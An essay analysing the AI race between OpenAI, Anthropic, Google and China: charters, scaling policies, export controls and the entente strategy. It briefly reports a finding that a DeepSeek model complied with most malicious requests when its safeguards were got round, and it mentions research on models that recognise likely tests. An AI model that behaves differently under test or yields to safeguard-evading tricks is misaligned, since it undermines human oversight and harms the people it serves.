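This is close to what *Racing to the Precipice* calls full enmity, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Musk also had a rule of thumb that overestimating competitors was far better than underestimating them. If two AI laboratories both follow that rule, each will speed up to beat a rival it has overestimated.

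OpenAI was bidding against DeepMind for staff before it had done any research. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his staff, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, later recorded that the founding team had been offered $175,000 each and got another $100,000 the day after the launch. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook.

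OpenAI's founders said little of this in public. While drafting the announcement, Brockman wrote that he wanted to move the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added that this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. So in 2015 the founders believed the race narrative and acted on it, but they gave the public a friendlier message instead of spreading it.

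An outsider, whose name is blacked out in the emails, warned Musk in January 2016 that giving powerful AI to everyone might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his colleagues that they could become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

### A promise to stop competing

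In its 2018 Charter, a little over two years after it launched, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". To reduce that risk, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger for this would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

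The idea is good in theory. If two laboratories sincerely made this promise to each other, their enmity would fall close to zero.

OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was "value-aligned", and its founders, who had started the laboratory to keep Google from winning, were unlikely to say that Google was. OpenAI would also have to know how close the rival was, which the rival would probably keep secret. The promise also applies only to a company that thinks it is behind, so two companies that each believe they are slightly ahead can both keep racing without breaking it.

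The same Charter contains the case for staying in the race. OpenAI argued that campaigning for safety and good policy was not enough, so OpenAI had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities. The Charter gives no evidence for this claim.

OpenAI was still using the promise to reassure people in 2023. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise and a cap on shareholder earnings among the parts of the company's structure that gave it good incentives. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

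It is now unclear whether the promise still stands. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, writing instead that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's commitment to step aside. That may go too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact. But Altman didn't explain what had happened to the clause, even though he promised in the new principles to be transparent about how and why they change.

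There is no sign that OpenAI has ever stepped aside for a competitor. It came closest in September 2026, when Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. OpenAI then revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*), but all three kept competing.

In a later blog post, quoted by Euronews, Altman compared the prospect of AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and concluded that nobody should have the ring. His description fits the emails from 2015 and 2016 quite well.

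### Anthropic's version

The researchers who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 had a different main reason for building frontier models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level and that some safety techniques work only on large models, so researchers who refused to work with such models would be studying the wrong thing. Anthropic admitted that this created a dilemma, since research meant to make AI safer could also speed up the release of dangerous systems.

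This argument requires Anthropic to be near the front of the race, but doesn't require it to win. The company said it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude the following year, once other companies' public models had narrowed the gap. In a March 2022 podcast, Amodei said Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or trying to build models far bigger than anyone else's.

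In *Anthropic*, a page of published notes, the designer and researcher Andy Matuschak objected that Anthropic had said nothing about incentives. He argued that its founders, funders and staff would all face enormous pressure to go faster, and that if they expected to resist it, they needed to explain how. He also found no account of how the company's actions would affect other laboratories, and that effect determines whether joining a race makes it safer.

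A month after publishing its core views, Anthropic was making a different case to investors. In a pitch obtained by TechCrunch, it proposed spending a billion dollars over 18 months to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. It was in effect describing a race that could be won, because it predicted that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

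But at least one early backer, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and funds much AI safety work, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than competing models. Some members of the safety community felt deceived. Anthropic employees replied that the company had never made an explicit commitment, and defenders pointed out that the new model did only slightly better on most tests than OpenAI's GPT-4, which was a year old.

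The two stories can be reconciled. Start-ups exaggerate to investors, and a company could train the best model, keep it private for research and release only its second best. But nobody seems to have told the safety community that this was the plan, and Anthropic benefited from the impression that it would stay behind its competitors, because engineers who worried about a race were more willing to work there.

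By 2026 Anthropic was clearly at the frontier, having built Mythos, the model whose hacking ability led to Trump's order on testing. It restricted access to the model, as one would hope a careful developer in the lead would do. A critic could answer that the world needed protection from Mythos only because Anthropic had built it.

### What to do about rivals that don't pause

Anthropic answers Matuschak's question about other laboratories with what it calls a race to the top, in which one company's good safety practice pushes the others to match it. Its main tool for this was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. In the first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached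 the next level of danger.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that making unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

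The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also makes some promises that depend on what its rivals do.

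| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All leading competitors can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay |
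| Close competitors have weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The promises in the first two rows apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

Game theory would recommend much of this, both for an assurance game and for the leader in the model by Roussel and colleagues. But the second promise binds Anthropic only if it has strong evidence that *every* close competitor is being careful, so one secretive company would be enough to release it. People who talk about an AI race believe they are in the situation in the last row, where Anthropic has promised least.

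Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew a promise because of what it expected its competitors to do. As in the worked example with two governments, a loss of trust was enough to weaken restraint. Anthropic did, however, have real grounds for pessimism after watching its competitors for two and a half years.

The change may be smaller than the headlines suggested. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee giving personal views, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise its key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also concedes that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. That impression helped Anthropic while it lasted. A pledge that a company can withdraw if competitors do not match it still has some value, but competitors have less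 reason to trust it than a binding one.

### The case that they made things worse

Some of Anthropic's fiercest critics belong to the effective altruism community, which helped to staff and fund it. One criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 was that Anthropic's leading researchers had always been moderate accelerationists, who sped up AI considerably while talking sincerely about safety.

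This charge partly concerns events before Anthropic existed, when Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, because the lead would give his team time to make them safe. For GPT-3, he wanted to use ten thousand of the best available chips at once, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually.

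The plan depended on keeping the results under control, which Amodei's team did not do. In January 2020 several future founders of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Any competitor could conclude from the paper that spending more money would probably produce better models. That June OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, sooner than Amodei had wanted.

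One defence of going fast at that time is that waiting would have created a "hardware overhang". Chips would have kept improving, so somebody could later have scaled up very suddenly, leaving society little time to adapt. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI in those years, thinks in hindsight that this effect was real and large. The critics reply that AI companies' demand for chips is one reason there are so many chips. Both effects probably exist, and it is hard to say which was bigger.

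Other critics ask who could make Anthropic stop. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in it, helps choose the board and is supposed to consider the public interest. Critics complain that the trust has appointed people known for building businesses, such as Reed Hastings of Netflix, and they doubt that it could remove the chief executive. In April 2026, after these complaints, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This should help the trust learn about dangers, but critics had questioned whether it could act on them.

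The broadest charge is that every new safety-minded laboratory added a competitor. People worried about AI risk gave early support to DeepMind. Others who distrusted DeepMind under Google founded OpenAI, and some who came to distrust OpenAI founded Anthropic. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like rush towards ever more powerful models.

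This history looks uncomfortably like the invented example above, with two groups joining in turn because they distrusted whoever was there already. Anthropic's split from OpenAI added a competitor, but it may also have slowed OpenAI for a while, because Anthropic's founders took their skills with them. The split clearly brought more money into AI development. Amazon alone had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, and most of that would probably not have gone to OpenAI, which was tied to Amazon's rival Microsoft.

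### What other companies copied

The defenders' best evidence is that other companies adopted policies like Anthropic's. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewritten version of its policy, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had introduced broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original. OpenAI's came out three months after the original, and Google DeepMind's came out after eight. Some companies also built filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, as Anthropic had done.

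It is harder to show that the other companies were copying Anthropic. The British government asked the leading companies to describe their scaling policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so they would have had to publish something anyway. Christiano, who was not running a frontier company, had also been developing and promoting the idea. But Anthropic's staff had been urging the British and American governments to adopt this approach, so they may have been partly responsible for the request. Anthropic probably led the other companies to publish their policies sooner and shaped the form they took.

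Other companies adopted the practice of writing down dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for. But Anthropic's commitment to stop, the most demanding part of its policy, did not make companies generally willing to pause alone. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind now suggest that no single company can slow down without regulation. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to stop on the ground that others were blazing ahead, which it would not have needed to do if the race to the top had worked as intended.

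Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, this would persuade other companies and governments to act. It is fairly candid that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer say that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high, and newer models came out before the longer laboratory trials finished.

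### Influence over law

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says frameworks of this kind were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. GovAI is part of the same community, but its claim is easy to check because these measures require large developers to write and publish documents much like the ones companies were already writing. Legislators find it easier to require what companies have shown they can do. This is the clearest benefit of having a safety-minded company at the frontier.

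Anthropic's behaviour while such laws were under discussion is less impressive. It declined to support the first version of SB 1047 and asked for penalties after harm occurred instead of enforcement beforehand. It argued that the state should not prescribe safety practices because nobody yet knew which were best. After the bill was amended, Amodei told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Some supporters considered this one of the most helpful things anyone did for the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

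In 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who then ran its policy work, criticised the RAISE Act and warned that its fines were a risk to smaller companies. The bill's sponsor answered that it applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training. Anthropic now lists the act among the laws that fulfilled its hopes. It did endorse SB 53 before the legislature passed it, so overall it has supported transparency rules and resisted stronger ones. A company that had stayed out of the race might have asked for stronger rules, but legislators might also have listened to it less.

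Anthropic describes federal policy as a disappointment because Washington had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. But the company has also argued that the United States must stay ahead of China, which probably made that shift harder to resist.

### Research that needs frontier models

Both companies say that safety research requires the most capable models. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with them. OpenAI wants to build such models anyway, but its claim is plausible. For example, nobody could study how models behave when they identify a situation as a likely test until there were models that could do so.

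The research can also speed up the race. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a method for training AI from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and say which they prefer. The method was meant to help AI pursue goals that are hard to specify, and it needed human judgements on less than 1 per cent of the system's actions. It later helped to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Language models that follow instructions are safer, but they are also much easier to sell.

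The argument is a weaker reason to start a company than it was in 2021, because researchers anywhere can now download open-weight models that are close to the frontier, such as Kimi K3. Someone with access to the newest private models still has to study the dangers that appear there first, but they need not own the company, since a law could require developers to give outside researchers access.

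### Was there already a race in 2022?

The years around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 suggest that companies were not racing as fast as they could before the safety-minded laboratories joined in. If they had been, those laboratories could have made little difference.

Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the company had built a chatbot but had not opened it to the general public. Hao reports that GPT-3 had made some impression in 2020. DeepMind put more resources into language models, and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not take his advice. Facebook researchers asked for similar resources, but management wasn't interested. Chinese companies treated large language models as one line of research among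 others.

After ChatGPT's release, Google declared a "code red", merged its two AI laboratories and built Gemini. That was a race by the strict definition, because the company sped up out of fear that a competitor would take its business. Chinese companies and investors also began to spend heavily. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for the technology before somebody had shown what it was good for.

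The race between companies is real, and OpenAI did more than anyone to start it. But it did so by releasing ChatGPT, and once Google's managers saw how many people were using it, they didn't need anyone to tell them they were in a race. Race talk mattered earlier, because fear of Google was one of Altman and Musk's reasons for founding OpenAI.

Anthropic's share of the responsibility is smaller and harder to determine. It had Claude in 2022 but didn't release it that year. Amodei later said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration at the end of 2022, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. That seems right about the company, but ChatGPT was built on GPT-3 and on training with human feedback, and Amodei had helped create both at OpenAI.

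Any estimate of how much sooner the race began because of these people is a guess. One critic estimates that OpenAI brought it forward by a few years or more. Chips were getting cheaper and the transformer was public, so another company would surely have built a popular chatbot eventually. That company might have been less careful, as the founders feared.

The founding of OpenAI is the episode in the history of AI that most resembles Merton's bank run. DeepMind was trying to build AGI in 2015, so OpenAI's founders were partly right about their rival. But they thought it was on course to win, and its owner, Google, turned out to be slow to fund the approach that worked and reluctant to release what it had. About seven years later, Google responded to OpenAI by becoming the fast and determined competitor the founders had feared.

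## Have safety advocates used rivalry with China to win money and influence?

In 2015 OpenAI's founders feared Google but said little about it in public. Two years later Sam Altman asked the US government for billions of dollars to keep up with a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". When intelligence officials asked how he knew about it, he replied, "I've heard things", according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. Kanchwala (2026) adds, in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project.

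Both articles summarise the same New Yorker investigation, so they don't confirm each other. If the story is right, the head of a laboratory founded to make AI safe tried to raise money by citing a race with China that nobody could find evidence of. The pitch doesn't seem to have worked, and OpenAI later got its billions from Microsoft.

The investigation also describes a stranger scheme from 2017, in which OpenAI would play governments such as China's and Russia's against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for its technology. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on ethics, had suggested an international body for cooperation on AI safety, to avoid anything like the nuclear arms race. Greg Brockman reportedly preferred the scheme, which staff called the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, compared it to a prisoner's dilemma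 in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be risky. His words could equally be a criticism or a recommendation.

Such a plan could be lucrative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technology costs 10 and that a country which has it while its rival doesn't gains 25 at the rival's expense. If only one country buys, it comes out 15 ahead after paying, and its rival loses 25. If both buy, neither has an advantage and each is down 10. Each is therefore better off buying, whatever the other does. The company then collects 20, whichever country is ahead, although both countries would have been better off if neither had bought.

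OpenAI dropped the idea months later, after employees threatened to quit. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes a reply that people had only been discussing how to "encourage cooperation between nations". The New Yorker, citing documents from the time, maintains that the plan was real and popular with executives.

Anthropic also used race language to raise money in its 2023 pitch to investors, but there is no sign in the pitch that it used China to do so. The line that TechCrunch published, about companies getting too far ahead for anyone to catch up, did not mention China. Readers have disagreed about who "anyone" was. Anthropic may have meant only that newcomers such as the French start-up Mistral would never catch up, in which case it could have planned to stay level with OpenAI. Others found that reading odd because the document asked for a billion dollars.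 On either reading, an investor who believes that today's leaders will soon be too far ahead to catch has a reason to invest now.

### Where the October 2022 export controls came from

Influence is harder to trace than money. The best-documented case is the export controls that the Biden administration imposed on China in October 2022. The Wire China (2025) interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymously, about the controls.

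The legal tools came from the first Trump administration. In 2019 it barred companies from selling American technology to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms giant, without a licence. Suppliers argued that goods they shipped from other countries were not American exports. In 2020 officials turned to an obscure provision, the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere in the world with American inputs or know-how. This let them stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei with chips made abroad. The administration also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of its most advanced chipmaking machines.

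Around the same time, two groups of analysts were working out how to use chips to keep the United States ahead in AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by Eric Schmidt, recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report. At the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control over chips and chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny led CSET and also sat on the commission.

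By 2021 all four men had joined the Biden administration, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They had instructions from the presidential transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. With support from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they extended the plan to AI chips. Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow, but his instruction on technological competition with China in general was "Go for the jugular." He had approved the plan by early 2022. Several former officials named Chhabra as a key architect.

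The Commerce Department published the rules on 7 October 2022. Selling high-performance AI chips to China now required a licence, which the department would normally refuse. Doug O'Laughlin, a chip industry analyst, had not expected the government to stop AI chip sales to China altogether, and he called it "a strangling".

### Were safety advocates responsible?

The jobs and reports are documented, and critics link them to AI safety mainly through Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which funded CSET from the start. Its three grants to CSET up to August 2021 came to about $102 million, and after the third, CSET put its total funding at over $100 million. The foundation also supported RAND and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices.

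| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy recommends $55 million to launch CSET |
| January 2021 | $8 million more for CSET |
| August 2021 | $38.9 million more for CSET |
| By early 2022 | Biden approves the export controls |
| 2022 | The Horizon Institute starts, with $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department publishes the controls |
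| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy gives RAND $5.5 million |
| October 2023 | It gives RAND $10.5 million, and the Commerce Department tightens the controls |

The gifts to RAND came too late to affect the original decision. Matheny, who was RAND's chief executive by then, could spend the April money at his discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023). Good Ventures says the same of the October money, some of which went to a new centre for research on China. RAND may have had some influence on the revised controls of October 2023. Matheny told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, though he had an incentive to tell his staff that their work mattered.

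Open Philanthropy's published reasons for creating CSET read almost like a warning against what followed. *Georgetown University* (2019) endorses the view of Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, that national security officials often focus too much on technological superiority and wrongly equate it with security. The foundation worried about accidents and arms races, and wrote that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse". In September 2022 Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan had not come from CSET, but people who had were building the policy he described.

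The foundation had also written that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House, and in August 2021 the foundation recommended another $38.9 million for CSET. It was evidently still satisfied with the think tank, but the grant doesn't show that the foundation asked for export controls or knew they were coming.

It is also unclear how much fear of AGI had to do with the decision. Biden's officials consistently said that slowing Chinese AI was necessary to slow China's military modernisation. Transformer writes that concern about AGI was part of the reason, but it also dates the administration's growing interest in AGI to the months after ChatGPT's release, when the controls were already in force. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, calls the military explanation "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and thinks the real aim is economic.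 A China hawk and someone afraid of runaway AI could have supported the same rule, so we can't work out which fear mattered more from where the people who wrote it used to work.

The United States would probably have restricted China's access to chips without any of these people. Trump's officials had begun to do so, and Republicans in Congress wanted Biden to go further. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles into the waters around the island, which a former official said made the work "all the more urgent". But Trump's administration had mostly acted against individual companies, while the 2022 rules covered a whole country and singled out AI. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says CSET and the commission influenced the thinking behind these policies more than any other institutions outside government.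 Their alumni probably made the controls broader and aimed them at AI.

### Fellows in Congress

The charge that attracted most attention at the time concerned junior staff. In October 2023, Lazzaro (2023) summarised a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay people who work in government. The Horizon Institute, founded in 2022 according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), has placed fellows with nine Republican offices in Congress and six Democratic ones. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave the institute $11.8 million in 2023.

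Some of Horizon's fellows worked on export controls. One went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the institute's profile of her mentions her work "supporting export controls". Another studied the controls at the bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The act would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

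Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls such arrangements a conflict of interest, because the fellows may help to write laws in which their funders have a stake. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their views and lets the host offices direct the fellows' work. The reply is somewhat convincing in the case of the House committee, because its Republican chairman was already attacking the Commerce Department for being too soft on China and probably needed little persuading. Still, an organisation that chooses which experts to train can influence which ideas senators hear when they want to draft a bill, even if it never tells anybody what to think.

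Much of the published account of this network comes from an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. A publication gains little by embarrassing its funder, so the parts about Open Philanthropy are hard to dismiss as self-serving. Any bias may lie in the article's emphasis, since it focuses much more on technology companies than on philanthropists. The officials who spoke to The Wire China had interests too, since former officials may like to be remembered for creating a landmark policy.

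### The case for a lead

Some people who fear an AI race also want their own country to be far ahead. Dario Amodei has defended this position since his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which set out the entente strategy and credited it to a RAND draft. Under this strategy, allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep the key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries what Transformer describes as a carrot and a stick. Those countries could share the economic benefits of AI if they became liberal democracies, or they could face a stronger military equipped with AI.

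Amodei returned to the subject in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success had led many people to doubt the export controls. He thought that even a tie in AI would be dangerous, because China could devote more talent, money and attention to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might then take "a commanding lead on the global stage". In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, quotes this claim and criticises the argument.

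The fullest version is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States adopts its own.

Anthropic's plan depends on compute. Chinese companies have talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but few good chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Even so, Anthropic puts the best Chinese models only "several months" behind, which it attributes to two practices. Chinese companies smuggle in restricted American chips, or rent them in data centres in South-East Asia, which they can do because the law covers the sale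 of chips but not remote access to them. They also use thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic expects that if the government stopped both, the gap would keep widening, because more compute allows more experiments and better models help to design their successors.

Anthropic wants the gap for both political and military reasons. One concern is that dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do that work for them. Anthropic also argues that if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds software weaknesses and combines them into attacks.

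The reason most relevant to the dispute about races is safety. If Chinese companies are level with or just behind American ones, Anthropic expects companies in both countries to release models sooner and with fewer precautions. It also expects governments to hesitate over safety rules for fear of falling behind. It argues that an American lead of a year or two would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, and thinks they would go better if the United States were far ahead.

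Two models give this some support. In *Racing to the Precipice*, close contests encourage risk-taking, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader pauses.

### Who would use the breathing room?

Anthropic's evidence that close competition makes developers careless is weaker. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Government testers also found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These are good reasons to worry about a Chinese company at the frontier, but they don't show that close competition made it careless. The company might have been just as lax if it had been two years ahead or behind.

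A lead over China also would not reduce competition inside the United States. In Anthropic's preferred future, a few American companies share the frontier, and OpenAI would compete with Anthropic just as hard if every Chinese developer disappeared. The best answer to this objection is that if all the leading companies were American, one government could make them slow down together, without a treaty or having to trust Beijing.

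The American government would have to want to use its lead for safety. A week after Anthropic published its paper, Trump cited the lead over China when he put off signing his order on testing AI models, and he cited it again in September when he rejected a slowdown. A president who wants to protect a lead will be reluctant to give up part of it for safety. Anthropic could reply that a lead of several months is too short to give any up, and that Trump would see a 24-month lead differently. That is possible, but Trump has not indicated how large a lead would be enough.

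Anthropic would also profit from much of what it recommends. A law against distillation would protect its models from low-cost imitation, and government help with exporting American AI would bring it customers. This doesn't make the argument wrong or insincere, and Amodei has been making it for years. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the debate, since it wants to sell chips to China, and it opposes the export controls that Anthropic supports.

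### A contest without a finish line

Anthropic objects to the word "race" and prefers "competition", because a race implies that one side will eventually win for good. It instead expects a continuing contest over who builds the best models, who uses them most widely at home, who sells them abroad, and whose society stays stable while the economy changes.

This is a sensible correction, and it resembles what critics of the race narrative say about economic growth, but Anthropic does not keep to it. The same paper describes the contest for AI leadership as "in large part a race for compute", calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity", hopes that democracies will be "winning in 2028", and says that the United States may be able to "lock in" its lead if it acts soon. If the lead compounds, as Anthropic argues, falling behind at the wrong moment could be permanent, which is very close to a finish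 line. An official in Beijing who read the paper would learn that an important American company wants China to be one or two years behind, with fewer chips, when the most powerful technology in history arrives, and replacing "race" with "competition" would not make this much less alarming.

The paper is therefore an example of the race narrative, though more careful than most. Anthropic says it wants to avoid a close race, and it gives reasons that readers could check.

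### Ding's seven objections

Ding compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and lists seven assumptions that he thinks the company has not justified.

| What Anthropic assumes, according to Ding | His objection |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI will arrive in about two years, so only this short period matters | In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and people have been saying "two years away" since at least 2017 |
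| Economies and armies will absorb it almost at once | Electricity changed armed forces gradually, over decades |
| If Chinese models are nearly as good, China will put them to better use | Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate |
| The only possible futures are democratic AI and authoritarian AI | The two industries are entangled: Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers a Chinese model |
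| Beijing would have had first use of a Chinese Mythos | There is something in this, but China's rules on reporting software flaws are ambiguous |
| Chinese developers depend on large-scale distillation | Action against it, if too broad, could hurt American developers |
| Close competition discourages responsible AI | A large American lead would not necessarily be safer |

The objection about dates is the weakest. Anthropic says it expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with Amodei's earlier forecast of 2026 or 2027. AI models already do most of the programming at the big developers, so the joke that AGI is always two years away is less persuasive than it used to be.

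Ding is more convincing on how long people take to make use of a new technology. He gives the example of three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code themselves. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what he calls "AI slop", and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI agents. An army or a whole economy would need much longer to adjust. Anthropic bases its claim that a government could field new military capabilities "in weeks, not years" on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, but Ding thinks people have exaggerated what AI has done for drones there.

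But some uses of AI can matter without spreading through a whole society. With help from Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could have used the same model without waiting for Chinese factories to modernise. AI could also speed up AI research inside just a few companies. Ding mentions this possibility but says little about it, as one of his readers complained.

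On whether a close race is more dangerous, Ding quotes *Racing to the Precipice*, which finds that adding teams can reduce the danger under some conditions. That finding does little to answer Anthropic, because it concerns the number of competitors and Anthropic is talking about the distance between them. Ding makes a better practical point, which is that governments may one day want to use the chips themselves to check on each other's AI projects, and tighter chip controls would make this cooperation harder. He allows that the controls might still be worth it, but thinks Anthropic should admit this drawback.

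The dispute over timing affects the policy more than any other. Export controls are most effective early, while China cannot make good chips for itself. The harm comes later, if China builds its own industry and supply chains that future American controls cannot reach. Someone who expects the decisive years to be 2026 to 2028 should care mostly about the early benefit. But if they expect AI to change the balance of power in the late 2030s, the later harm should matter more, and they might oppose the same controls even if they agree with Anthropic about everything else.

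Ding also offers an explanation for why the paper met so little expert criticism. He writes that many of the people best able to criticise it now work for Anthropic, including several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy, and that others hope to work there. He names nobody, and these people may have joined because they already agreed with the company. But his account suggests that the people who wrote the 2022 controls and the company now asking for stricter ones are not independent sources of advice.

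### Tegmark and the security dilemma

Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente strategy in 2024 for nearly the opposite reason. While Ding doubts that AI will soon transform the balance of power, Tegmark thinks AGI could arrive before anybody knows how to control it, in which case it makes little difference who builds it. He called the entente a delusion because he sees the competition as a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either builds AGI that nobody can control. He wanted each country, for its own survival, to stop its companies from building AGI but let them keep developing AI tools that people could control.

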